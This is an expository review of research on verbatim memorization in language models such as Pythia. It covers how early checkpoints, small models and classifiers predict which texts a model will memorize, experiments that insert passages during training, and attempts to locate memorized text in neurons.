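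A positive result is therefore good evidence that the model will memorize a text, but a negative result is weak evidence that it won't. The finished 12B model memorizes 1.62 percent of all sequences and 0.82 percent of those that the early checkpoint fails to reproduce, so a negative result only halves the risk.

Even that figure applies to text the checkpoint has already trained on. Biderman and colleagues compared checkpoints on the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had seen no others. They state this for their correlations between checkpoints, and it presumably holds for precision and recall too. An early checkpoint will probably be a worse guide for a sensitive document that comes later in the training order.

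The results were similar in other settings. When checkpoints of the 6.9B model predicted that model's own final list, recall rose from 0.513 to 0.918, and for the deduplicated 12B model it rose from 0.523 to 0.920. Small models were worse predictors when twice as many tokens had to match. The 1.4B model's recall fell from 0.554 to 0.497, and the 70M model's fell from 0.197 to 0.140.

### How recall grows with compute

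Developers often use scaling laws to plan large training runs. They plot a quantity such as loss against compute on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line to results from small models, and extend it to the large one. Biderman and colleagues found that precision and recall don't follow such a line. Recall doubles between the 70M and 410M models, a sixfold increase in size, but doubling it again takes a 17-fold increase, to 6.9B.

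Some bending in recall is inevitable, because recall cannot exceed 1 and the finished 12B model predicts its own list perfectly. Precision falls as fully trained models get larger, probably because small models memorize only the easiest sequences, which nearly every larger model also memorizes. For the 12B checkpoints, precision stays near 0.91 for most of training and rises only towards the end. A checkpoint's false positives are sequences that the model could reproduce at that point but later forgot, and late in training few updates remain in which it could forget them.

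Biderman and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained with equal compute. Below about 1 percent of the full compute budget, a larger model trained briefly had better recall than a smaller one trained for longer. Between about 1 and 10 percent, size made no difference, and above that, the smallest model whose training could use that much compute did best. If the researchers used the same seven checkpoints for every size, the result below 1 percent rests on only the 70M, 160M and 410M models, because no larger model has a checkpoint that used so little compute.

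For compute budgets above 1 percent of the final run's, they advise developers to train the smallest model that can use the budget without exceeding the final run's number of tokens, and to place the sensitive texts early in its training data. With a tenth of the final run's compute, a developer would train a 1.2B model on all 300 billion tokens instead of a 12B model on 30 billion. The table supports this choice, since the 1B model takes about half as much compute as the earliest 12B checkpoint and has slightly higher recall.

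Comparing small models and checkpoints at equal compute somewhat undervalues checkpoints, however. If the developer continues the run, a checkpoint takes no extra compute beyond the test, whereas a small model takes extra compute to train unless the developer has another use for it. It makes sense to test a small model before the run and checkpoints during it.

With either method, predictors that use less than half of the full run's compute find less than 70 percent of the memorized sequences, and the only predictor that finds more than 90 percent uses 86 percent of that compute. Average memorization is easier to forecast, since the memorization profiles that Lesci and colleagues estimated were similar across model sizes, but a developer cannot use an average to identify which documents the model will reproduce.

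### The correction

An early version of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Its abstract concluded that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller, fully trained models. The final version, published at NeurIPS in 2023, corrects the numbers and drops that conclusion. At 58 percent of the compute for the full 12B training run, the 6.9B model has a recall of 0.795 and the 12B checkpoint has a recall of 0.711. Checkpoints overtake the 6.9B model only after nearly three quarters of training.

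EleutherAI's web page for the study by Biderman and colleagues still shows the earlier abstract, which contains the old conclusion. Biderman and colleagues also repeat that conclusion in their 2026 position paper, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the forecasting method as insufficient and the problem as still open.

Correlations can also make checkpoints look more useful than they are. *LLM360* (2023) sampled 1,000 sequences from each of 360 portions of the training data of Amber, another open model, and found a strong correlation between checkpoints in what they memorized. When memorized sequences are rare, the correlation between two lists is approximately

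$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

For the earliest Pythia 12B checkpoint, this gives 0.68, which many researchers would call strong even though the checkpoint misses half of the memorized sequences.

### Which sequences the cheap tests miss

Small models are worst at predicting the memorization of rare text, which is often the text developers most want to protect. Prashanth and colleagues give counts for recitation, reconstruction and recollection in the deduplicated models, and these counts set an upper limit on a small model's recall in each class. For example, the 70M model reproduces 7 percent as many recollected sequences as the 12B model, so its recall in that class cannot exceed 7 percent.

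| Predictor | Highest possible recall, recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 23% | 55% | 7% |
| 1.4B | 57% | 90% | 44% |
| 6.9B | 90% | 98% | 84% |

Overall recall mostly reflects recitation, which makes up more than four fifths of the list. A developer worried about a letter that occurs twice in the training data should expect a small model to be worse at predicting whether the letter will be memorized than its overall recall suggests.

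Biderman and colleagues use "emergent" or "semi-emergent" to describe the memorization of sequences that only large models memorize. In AI research, "emergent" usually describes an ability that appears in large models but could not be predicted from the trend in smaller ones. The term fits single sequences better than the total number memorized, which grows fairly smoothly with model size. Even for single sequences, the jump may come from the all-or-nothing test for memorization.

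The strict test may also explain part of the low recall. If an early checkpoint got 98 percent of tokens right in the sequences that the finished model will reproduce, only about half of those sequences might pass, which is close to the recall of 0.500 in the table. The checkpoint could therefore contain much more information about later memorization than the yes-or-no test shows.

A developer could use that information by flagging every sequence with at least some lower number of correct tokens, such as 28. This would raise recall and probably lower precision, a trade-off that Biderman and colleagues said they would accept. They report only the strict version, so we don't know how much recall would improve.

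### A classifier at step 10,000

Eichin and colleagues replaced the strict test with a classifier based on continuous measurements. For each model they took 128 sequences in four groups of 32: recited, recollected, and two control groups that the finished model does not reproduce. Sequences in one control group had up to five copies in the training data, and those in the other had more than five, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing duplicated text.

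The simplest classifier used only the model's loss on each sequence. The full classifier added five features from a decomposition of that loss. Two measure how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights and how large an update the text would cause. The other three measure whether updates from that text, from other training data and from weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights) would lower or raise the loss.

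Each classifier was a linear model that combined features from a single checkpoint. The researchers divided the sequences into six parts and tested each part with a model fitted on the other five. Up to step 256, accuracy was between 67 and 69 percent with any set of features, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, the classifier for Pythia 1B reached 90.6 percent with all six features, 84.4 percent with loss alone, and 75.0 percent with the five other features. Accuracy with all six peaked at 96.1 percent at step 40,000.

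The extra features helped more in the 6.9B model, raising accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3 to 88.3 percent. Larger models also have low loss on much ordinary text, so loss alone predicts memorization less well.

These percentages come from few sequences. For the 1B model, the full classifier got 116 of 128 right, eight more than the loss classifier. If the full classifier corrected 12 of the loss classifier's errors and introduced four new ones, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The 6.9B result is stronger, with a difference of 14. The full classifier for Pythia 1B also stayed ahead at later checkpoints, but the sequences were the same each time, so this adds less evidence than new sequences would.

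The choice of controls may have helped the classifier a little. Eichin and colleagues took them from the end of the training data, so the model had not reached their recorded positions at any checkpoint before the last, though it had already trained on some of the memorized sequences. This bias is probably small at step 10,000, because the model had trained on few of the memorized sequences by then.

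### Why 90 percent accuracy can mean 8 percent precision

It would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier, with an accuracy of 90.6 percent at step 10,000, beats a 12B checkpoint with a recall of 50 percent. Half of the sequences in the classifier's sample were memorized. In the training data as a whole, only about one in a hundred is. Suppose that a test is right 90 percent of the time for both memorized and unmemorized text, and that a developer applies it to 100,000 sequences:

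| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized in the end | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not memorized | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |

Of the 10,800 flagged sequences, only 900 end up memorized, a precision of about 8 percent. Precision is this low even though the test wrongly flags just a tenth of the unmemorized sequences, because they outnumber the memorized ones 99 to 1.

The conversion also works in reverse. On a sample in which half of the sequences are memorized, the earliest 12B checkpoint would correctly classify nearly all the unmemorized sequences and half of the memorized ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. That is lower than the accuracy of the hypothetical test in the table, even though the checkpoint has far better precision. Accuracy on the full training data is also a poor measure, because a program that never flags anything would classify 98.4 percent of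 sequences correctly for the 12B model.

A precision of 8 percent might still be acceptable if the developer can remove flagged texts instead of abandoning the run. Imagine 10,000 sensitive documents, of which the model would memorize 100. The same hypothetical test would flag 90 of these and 990 others. Removing all 1,080 would cost the developer about 11 percent of the sensitive documents and cut the expected number of leaks from 100 to about 10. (This assumes that removing some texts does not cause the model to memorize others.)

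Nobody has shown that the classifier by Eichin and colleagues performs this well on ordinary training data. They excluded code and repetitive text, which make up much of what Pythia memorizes. They present the classifier as a proof of concept and consider it infeasible to compute its features for the whole dataset. A developer could more practically test a few thousand sensitive documents, which may be enough.

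### Predicting from the text itself

Biderman and colleagues ignored the content of the sequences and suggested that later work look for properties of the text that predict memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found such properties for distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. They fine-tuned Pythia 12B (trained the finished model further) on a million web texts of 256 tokens, then distilled it into Pythia 1.4B using the same texts. Given 50 tokens, the smaller model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 706 of the texts.

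They could identify these texts without any measurement from the distilled model. They used a logistic regression with only two features: how far a standard compression program could shorten the text, and the 12B model's perplexity on it. It found every memorized text in the test sets, with a precision of 0.994. In a version with more features, compressibility had by far the largest weight.

The test sets contained three unmemorized texts for each memorized one, but the ratio in the full million is about 1,400 to one. At the same false alarm rate, precision there would be about 26 percent. That is still useful, because a developer would have to remove fewer than 3,000 texts to catch all 706 memorized ones. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 and repeated the distillation, the new model memorized only four others.

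Developers who train a large model from scratch can't fully copy this method because it relies on a larger model that has already trained on the same texts. That larger model had also memorized about 98 percent of what the distilled model memorized. Distillation also seems to favour easy text, since Pythia 1.4B memorized more than twice as much with ordinary fine-tuning, including less predictable passages.

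The study also suggests that a small test model should belong to the same family as the final one. The 1.4B Pythia model memorized 96 percent of the texts that a fine-tuned Pythia 1B memorized. But Pythia shared no memorized texts with OLMo-2 or Qwen-3, two other model families, after training on the same data. An overlap of zero is surprising, since all three families were more likely to memorize compressible text. One possible cause is that each family splits text into tokens differently, so a 50-token prompt covers a different amount of text.

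*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) reports successful predictions of memorization after 0.2 to 0.4 of a pass over the training data, for models fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. Testing every text then takes as much compute as another third of a pass, which brings the total to about two thirds of a pass. The reference method, which trains 100 additional models, takes 150 times as much compute. The same procedure would save little for Pythia, where one pass is most of the training run.

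### What the early signals detect

An early classifier may succeed without detecting any effect of training on the sequences themselves. Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on recollected sequences separated from the controls at around step 1,000. These sequences have at most five copies. If the copies are at random places in training, the chance that the model has trained on at least one of them by then is

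$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{143{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3 percent. (It is closer to 5 percent if the count of five leaves out repeats from the second pass over the deduplicated data.) By step 10,000 the chance is still only about 30 percent, and for a text with a single copy it is 7 percent.

Most of the early difference must therefore come from something other than exposure to those exact texts. Most likely, many of the texts are predictable, either because they follow common patterns or because the model has trained on similar passages. This is an inference from the training order, and Eichin and colleagues did not test it. It is consistent with the results of Borkar and colleagues, whose texts all appeared in training equally often, yet compressibility still identified the ones that the distilled model memorized.

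How quickly the model learns a text may matter as well as how predictable the text is. Some of the added features measure how the model would respond to training on a text, so they could identify passages that it will learn quickly once it reaches them. That might be why adding these features gives better predictions than loss alone.

The distinction matters most for private information. A random account number is unpredictable until the model has trained on it, so a classifier that relies on predictability will probably rate it as safe, even if the model later memorizes it. Such a classifier would mostly flag stock phrases and familiar passages.

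Researchers could settle much of this with Pythia's training record. Among sequences that were eventually memorized, they could compare the classifier's accuracy on those whose first copy came before step 10,000 with its accuracy on those whose first copy came later. They could also compare the recall of the 12B checkpoint at 23 million sequences on text from before and after that point. If recall is about the same for both, the checkpoint's correct predictions depend little on training on the recorded copies. If recall is much lower for text the checkpoint has not reached, developers will have to put sensitive documents early in the run to get a useful warning.

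## Inserting new sequences to find causes

Pythia's training record shows that the texts a model reproduces usually have many copies, but not how much the copies contributed. A software licence with thousands of exact copies also has near-copies, stock phrases and a fixed layout, and any of these could explain why a model can recite it. Comparing checkpoints has a similar problem. The model at step 80,000 predicts text better than the model at step 10,000, but it has also trained on eight times as much text, which may include more copies of the passage in question. To separate these causes, researchers have to control which text a model trains on, how often and when.

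Huang and colleagues do this by continuing to train the same Pythia checkpoint in two separate runs. The control model is trained on ordinary Pile text, and the treatment model is trained on the same text with a few new passages inserted. The runs are otherwise the same apart from small numerical differences, so if the two models behave differently, the inserted passages must be the cause.

### How the insertion works

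1. Choose a checkpoint. Huang and colleagues used the deduplicated 160M, 2.8B and 6.9B models, mostly at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000.
2. Rebuild the optimizer state. A fresh Adam optimizer has no running averages, so its first update moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, and the first few batches have too much influence. To avoid this, start from an earlier checkpoint, such as step 79,000, train on a million examples with a fresh optimizer, and keep the optimizer's averages.
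3. Train the control model from the chosen checkpoint with these averages, on Pile text in its original order.
4. Train the treatment model in the same way, but replace an example with an inserted passage at regular intervals, such as once every 50,000 examples.
5. Prompt both models with parts of the passage and compare how far each can continue it.

The inserted passages have to be new to the model. Huang and colleagues took 100 passages of 256 tokens from documents published after 2020, when collection of the Pile ended. The sources were Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels, and code in three new programming languages. They used two search tools to confirm that no passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a second set with the same vocabulary but almost no predictable structure.

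To measure memorization, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the passage, let it generate 64 tokens greedily, and recorded the longest exact match. They left out prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation. Because the result is the longest match from hundreds of prompts, this measure is more lenient than the usual test, which uses one prompt per sequence.

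### Memorization after one exposure

For the one-exposure test, Huang and colleagues trained the 2.8B and 6.9B models for 200 steps from step 80,000, with a passage inserted into the first batch. They tested 16 passages and their shuffled versions, using batches of 8, 32 and 128 examples. The models reproduced less of the unshuffled passages when the batches were larger. At batch size 128, the longest match for the 6.9B model averaged 12 ± 3.7 tokens. For shuffled passages, the longest match was about 5 tokens for both models at every batch size.

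A model can predict some of those 12 tokens without having seen the passage. If it gets a third of the tokens right in unfamiliar text, it will by chance have a run of about five correct tokens somewhere in a passage of this length, and a longer run if the predictable words are next to each other.

The longest match came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because Adam's running averages carry a batch's gradient into later updates. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports a similar delay in another model, whose loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it. A researcher who tests a model immediately after the exposure will therefore miss the peak.

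Several choices in the experiment made memorization easier than in pretraining. The examples had 224 tokens instead of 2,048, and even the largest batch had an eighth of the usual number of examples. The passage therefore made up 1/128 of that batch, about 73 times its share of a real Pythia batch. For the 2.8B model, the learning rate was a third higher than in the original run at that step. Since the models still reproduced so little, the experiment is strong evidence that a typical passage needs more than one exposure.

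The experiment gives weaker evidence about exceptions, meaning passages that a model memorizes after one exposure. If none of the 16 passages came near 32 tokens, the true share of such passages could still be as high as 17 percent. The 6.9B model's recollected sequences make up about one in 700 training sequences, so passages learned in one exposure could account for some of them and still not appear in a sample of 16.

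Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at rare texts that the 6.9B model had memorized in its original training. They drew 2,500 memorized sequences and counted how often a 16-token piece of each occurred in about 10 million training sequences. For 94 percent, it occurred at least once per 5 million. They sorted the other 6 percent, about 150 sequences, by hand:

| Type | Share | Description | Example |
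|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Fixed text whose changing parts are in the prompt | Java methods that read and set a variable named in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A version with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers inside the text |
| Induction | 17% | Ordered numbers or repeated elements | Rows of consecutive numbers in a data file |
| Composition | 8% | Common patterns combined by a rule in the prompt | Liver enzymes, each with its abbreviation, full name and older name |

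Huang and colleagues call single-exposure memorization an illusion, but the illusion differs between types of sequence. A model may complete a row of numbers without having memorized anything, whereas it completes the psalm because it memorized other versions.

The counting method also leaves some doubt about how rare these sequences were. The sample covered about 7 percent of the training run's sequences, so a text with ten copies would appear in it less than once on average. Some of the 150 sequences may therefore have had ten or more exact copies.

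### Later checkpoints and larger models

Huang and colleagues tested whether better models memorize more readily by inserting the same passages into training resumed from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. For each model size, they used the same Pile text, optimizer state and learning rate, so that only the starting weights differed. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of the passages, even when the passages were shuffled, although the models usually memorized shuffled passages less well than the originals.

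The result for shuffled text mostly supports the idea that ordinary text is easier to memorize, because the model can already predict part of it and has less left to learn. The competing idea is that strange text might be easier, because its rare token combinations could act as labels under which the model stores the rest. The 2.8B model at step 10,000 was the one exception to the overall pattern, and the gap between ordinary and shuffled text narrowed when passages appeared once every 10,000 examples instead of every 50,000.

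This experiment holds constant some things that change during real pretraining, including the learning rate. In the original run, the learning rate at step 80,000 is less than half its maximum, so each new text changes the model less. A model at that step may be better at storing text and still store less from each exposure. That would reconcile these results with those of Lesci and colleagues, who found larger immediate effects early in training.

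The three checkpoints were at 0.7, 7 and 56 percent of training, so a peak between them could also have been missed. Biderman and colleagues' 2026 position paper cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training. They regard how spare capacity, language ability and competing data interact as an open problem.

The 2.8B model memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. Larger Pythia models also memorized more in their original training, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of size. To fit each model on one graphics processor, Huang and colleagues used batches of 40 examples for the 2.8B model and 128 for the 160M model, so a passage had about three times as much weight in the larger model's batch. But the larger model also had a lower learning rate and, at the lower frequency, went through 1,250 updates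 between copies, compared with about 390 for the smaller model. It is hard to say whether these differences together favored the larger or the smaller model.

### Which tokens depend on the prompt

Inserted text also lets researchers study how a model produces a passage it has memorized. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. If this changes the output, the output depended on that value.

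In the first set of tests, both runs used the treatment model. One run processed a prompt that leads to a memorized passage, and the other processed random text from the Pile. The researchers copied the residual stream at one layer and one token position from the random run into the memorized run, then checked whether the model still predicted the next memorized token. They repeated this for every layer and every position in the prompt. Let $c_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ that change the prediction. The dependence of the $t$-th memorized token on the prompt is then

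$$d_t=\max_l c_l .$$

A value of 1 means that at least one location in the prompt is indispensable, and 0 means that no single replacement has any effect. (The paper prints the formula as $1-\max_l p_l$, where $p_l$ is the share of replacements that leave the token unchanged. That contradicts its own explanation, which requires the minimum of $p_l$.)

The first token always depends on the prompt, but many later ones do not, and the share that does falls as the passage continues. Tokens that don't depend on the prompt tend to depend on nearby grammar, such as a closing bracket on the opening one or an object on its verb. Where a token did depend on the prompt, the replacements mostly mattered up to the middle layers, which suggests that the model was using processed information and not just the identity of individual tokens.

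Changing the wording of the prompt gave similar evidence. Similar meaning makes recall more likely but does not guarantee it. The 6.9B model can complete the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, about the Dursleys of Privet Drive. It still did so when the address became Oak Street, or when the family became the Slytherins at number twenty-one. It also did so for the Weasleys "residing at four Privet Drive", but when the Weasleys lived at "number four, Privet Drive", it instead wrote that they were expecting their first child.

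### Moving values between the two models

The second set of tests copies values from the treatment model into the control model, which has never trained on the passage. This makes sense here because both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on nearly identical text. It normally wouldn't, because separately trained models represent information differently. As a check, Huang and colleagues copied the residual stream after the last layer, and the control model predicted the right memorized token 85 percent of the time.

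They used the 160M model from step 80,000 and examined 2,000 tokens in 120 memorized passages, some of them shuffled. The control model, which had never trained on the passages, predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly on its own, so general language ability is enough to explain that quarter. The other three quarters depend on something the treatment model learned from the inserted text, and the rest of the analysis covers only these.

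For each layer, Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether its MLP had stored something new or was doing its ordinary job on unusual input. They compared three interventions on the control model:

| Quantity | Values copied from the treatment model |
|---|---|
| $p_{\text{none}}$ | The residual stream before the layer and the output of the layer's attention heads, but not the input to its MLP |
| $p_{\text{in}}$ | The same values, plus the input to the MLP |
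| $p_{\text{out}}$ | The same values as for $p_{\text{none}}$, plus the output of the MLP |

Each quantity is the share of cases in which the control model then predicts the memorized token. For $p_{\text{in}}$, the control model's own MLP has to process the treatment model's input. The ratio

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

measures how much of the MLP's contribution the control model's weights can supply. Suppose that the three shares are 20, 44 and 60 percent. The treatment model's MLP adds 40 points, the control model's MLP adds 24 when it receives the same input, and $R$ is 0.6. The same calculation works for attention heads. $R$ means little in layers where the denominator is close to zero.

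For the next token, $R$ was above 0.5 in most layers, but around 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorized information. Copying values from a single layer almost never made the control model produce four memorized tokens in a row.

Huang and colleagues also trained the 160M model on inserted passages with parts of the model frozen. When a passage appeared every 10,000 examples and the attention heads were frozen, the model still memorized about 40 tokens, 80 percent as many as with all weights trainable. When a passage appeared every 50,000 examples, neither the MLPs nor the attention heads could memorize it alone. They conclude that the MLPs are strictly necessary, while existing attention patterns are largely sufficient. The comparison is uneven, though, because the MLPs hold 35 percent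 of the model's weights and the attention heads hold 17 percent.

### Does this mean that memorization is not localized?

Huang and colleagues argue that their results, together with their tests of unlearning methods, challenge the view that verbatim memorization comes from specific weights or mechanisms. *Position* goes further and says that over half of the successful interventions rely only on general language-modelling components. This overstates the result, because $R$ tests one component at a time, and that component's input comes from the treatment model, which has already trained on the passage.

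A high $R$ in most layers is therefore compatible with localization. A model could store a passage entirely in the MLP of layer 1 and use every later layer only to pass the information on. The control model's later layers could do that too if they received the right input, so $R$ would be high everywhere except in layer 1. The actual pattern, with low values in a few lower layers, looks like a weaker version of this. Eichin and colleagues also found that lower layers were the most involved in memorizing, and that changing a small set of influential weights could remove memorization from the finished model.

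Tests within one model don't settle the question either. A memorized token may be independent of the original prompt because the model is now using the memorized tokens that followed the prompt. A lookup table that stored the next token for every run of five tokens would show no dependence on the prompt after the fifth step, even though it contained only memorized text. Information can also be present in several places. If two words in the prompt each identify the passage, replacing one changes nothing. These tests also replace the values a model computes from a prompt, so they cannot show which weights hold the passage.

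The evidence also comes mostly from one small model. Huang and colleagues ran the tests between models and the frozen-weight experiment only on the 160M model. They checked the tests within one model on 50 passages that the 6.9B model had memorized from the Pile, and the results were consistent. The 160M model has 12 layers, and a larger model might divide the computation among its layers differently.

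The results count against the simplest form of localization, in which the prompt creates one internal state that contains the whole continuation. They also show that a model uses a good deal of ordinary language processing when it recites a text. Recitation could still depend on a small number of weights, and researchers have to search for those weights directly to test this.

### Inserting text from the start of training

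Continuing from a checkpoint takes little compute, but it covers only a short part of training, usually with small batches. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted text throughout full training runs. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions added. They randomly assigned each added text to have 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so the number of copies did not depend on how simple the text was. Smaller datasets used fewer levels. The additions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller training set, and each one went between two existing documents, as a normal document would.

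Texts with zero copies provide a fair comparison group. The table gives the AUC of the loss attack in separating inserted texts from that group, for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single copy has a very small but detectable effect, and it can change a model's behaviour. The models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three test sets more accurately after seeing each question once. Memorization is detectable after fewer copies with some measures than with others. For Wikipedia passages, the loss of the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was clearly different after four copies, but verbatim reproduction began to differ only at 16.

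Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. They conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the data, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. They compared only two sizes of training set, which shows the direction of the effect but not that the ratio alone determines it. If it did, five copies in 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as one copy in 100 billion. The 8B model memorized texts with fewer copies than the 1B model needed, so a developer who enlarges both the model and the training set may not reduce memorization much.

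Six more 1B models test whether the timing of insertions matters. When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized the sequences, and earlier checkpoints show it forgetting them. When the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. This is better evidence that order matters than Pythia's natural data provides, because a repeated text there usually has copies throughout training. The result supports putting sensitive text early in training, but only if every copy is early. The experiment can't separate the effect of time since the last exposure from the effects of other things that change during training, such as the learning rate.

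*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, mentions a possible effect in the opposite direction. The developers inserted passages from old books between 1 and 128 times, and the models seemed to memorize those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens of training more strongly than those inserted in the next 3 trillion. But the developers used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a complete passage. Recall was about the same as for unseen text however often a passage appeared, so any effect of timing was small and is only weak evidence against the Hubble result.

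The reverse experiment is to remove text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained a model, found 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. When the researchers deleted every stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share fell to about 1 percent, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched for near-copies of a few of the sequences that the new model could still complete after exact deletion, and found some every time.

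Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the test with OLMo-2-1B, a newer model in the OLMo family. They removed all exact copies of 1,000 memorized sequences and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens, but it still completed 74.4 percent of the sequences. Many of the memorized texts they found were licences and other boilerplate, such as advertisements for a family-history website, which exist in many versions. The percentage would probably be much lower for private letters. The original model is also an imperfect baseline, because they chose sequences that it could complete at step 90,000, and it completed fewer of them at other checkpoints.

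These results match the "variation" type that Huang and colleagues found by hand, and they come from directly comparing models trained with and without the exact text. Deleting the exact copies of a text but leaving the near-copies is therefore a poor way to find out what a model would have done without that text.

### Choices that can mislead

| Choice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The same rate per example can mean different rates per token. Huang and colleagues based their rates on examples of 2,048 tokens but trained on examples of 256, so a passage every 50,000 examples was eight times as frequent per token. |
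| Batch size | In a small batch, one passage has a large share of the update. More updates also separate two copies, which gives the model more chances to forget. |
| Optimizer state | A fresh optimizer exaggerates the first update, which favours a passage in the first batch. The next few updates are also too large and may erase some of what the model learned. |
| Kind of text | Ordinary prose includes words that the model can predict anyway. Shuffled text avoids this, but is unlike most text that people worry about. |

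In the experiments with repeated passages, rebuilding the optimizer state from step 0 or step 79,000 did not change which checkpoints memorized more, so an approximate state is probably good enough for such comparisons. An approximation may no longer be necessary for Pythia-1B, because EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes files that include the optimizer state for each checkpoint.

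Inserting many texts into one run saves money but assumes that the texts do not affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this before the main run by training a checkpoint briefly on the data for one experiment and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no interactions among the experiments they could test this way, which did not include the removal experiment. The method did detect interactions between standard test sets. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points.

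Researchers should also check that the inserted text ended up where they intended. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a run of OLMo 2 with 12,414 inserted copies of documents and uses the Allen Institute's own run as the control. After training, the researchers confirmed that every copy was at its planned position and that 3,700 randomly chosen positions without insertions were identical to the original data. Most Pythia experiments could include the same check, since the original batches are public.

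## Searching for memorized text in neurons and attention heads

The insertion experiments did not settle whether a model relies on a small part of its network to recite a particular text. Other researchers have searched for such parts directly, mainly among feed-forward neurons and attention heads. If the search worked well enough, a developer could stop a trained model from reciting a private address by switching off a few hundred neurons. So far, researchers can find neurons that a model needs to recite a given text, but the model usually needs them for other text too.

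### What it would mean to store a text in a neuron

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The output of the whole layer is therefore

$$o=\sum_i h_i v_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its output vector. Training could store a text by adjusting some neurons so that they become active on its opening words and make the right next word more probable. But nothing forces training to use only a few neurons for this, or to reserve them for one text.

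Researchers who say that they have located a text in certain neurons may mean any of three things:

- **The neurons are active.** Their activations differ when the model recites the text. Recording the activations is enough to show this.
- **The output depends on the neurons.** The model stops reciting the text when researchers switch them off, which is called ablation.
- **The neurons serve only this text.** Switching them off leaves everything else that the model does unchanged.

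Ablating a neuron can disrupt a memorized text even if the neuron isn't specific to that text. Suppose a neuron makes line breaks more probable. It is active when the model recites a sonnet, and without it the model may run two lines together and lose its place. But the model needs the neuron for every other poem too, so it would be misleading to say that it stores the sonnet. Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. If two neurons can each supply the same word, switching off only one changes nothing.

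### INJ: hiding a text and looking for it

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for methods that search for the neurons storing memorized text. In the INJ benchmark, they know which neurons store the text because they put it there.

The researchers took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested had trained on older text. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1 or 1 percent of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05. At that loss, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95 percent. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so 0.1 percent is about 520 neurons.

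A localization method then gives every neuron in the altered model a score and selects the highest-scoring ones in each layer. The benchmark measures recall, here the share of the trained neurons that the method selected. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | How it scores a neuron | Time per text, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-out | Rise in the loss on the text when only this neuron is off | 8.5 hours |
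| Activations | Average size of the neuron's contribution, $\lvert h_i\rvert\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ | 0.3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | Effect on the probability of the right tokens as activations rise from zero to their real values | 43 minutes |
| Slimming | A learned multiplier between 0 and 1 | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | A learned multiplier, pushed towards exactly 0 or 1 | 1 minute |

Integrated gradients deal with a weakness of ordinary gradients. When a model is almost certain of the next token, a small change to any one neuron has hardly any effect, so every neuron looks unimportant. The method therefore scales a layer's activations $h$ up from zero and adds up the gradients along the way:

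$$A_i=h_i\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}\right|_{\alpha h}d\alpha,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct token. The score is the average over the continuation.

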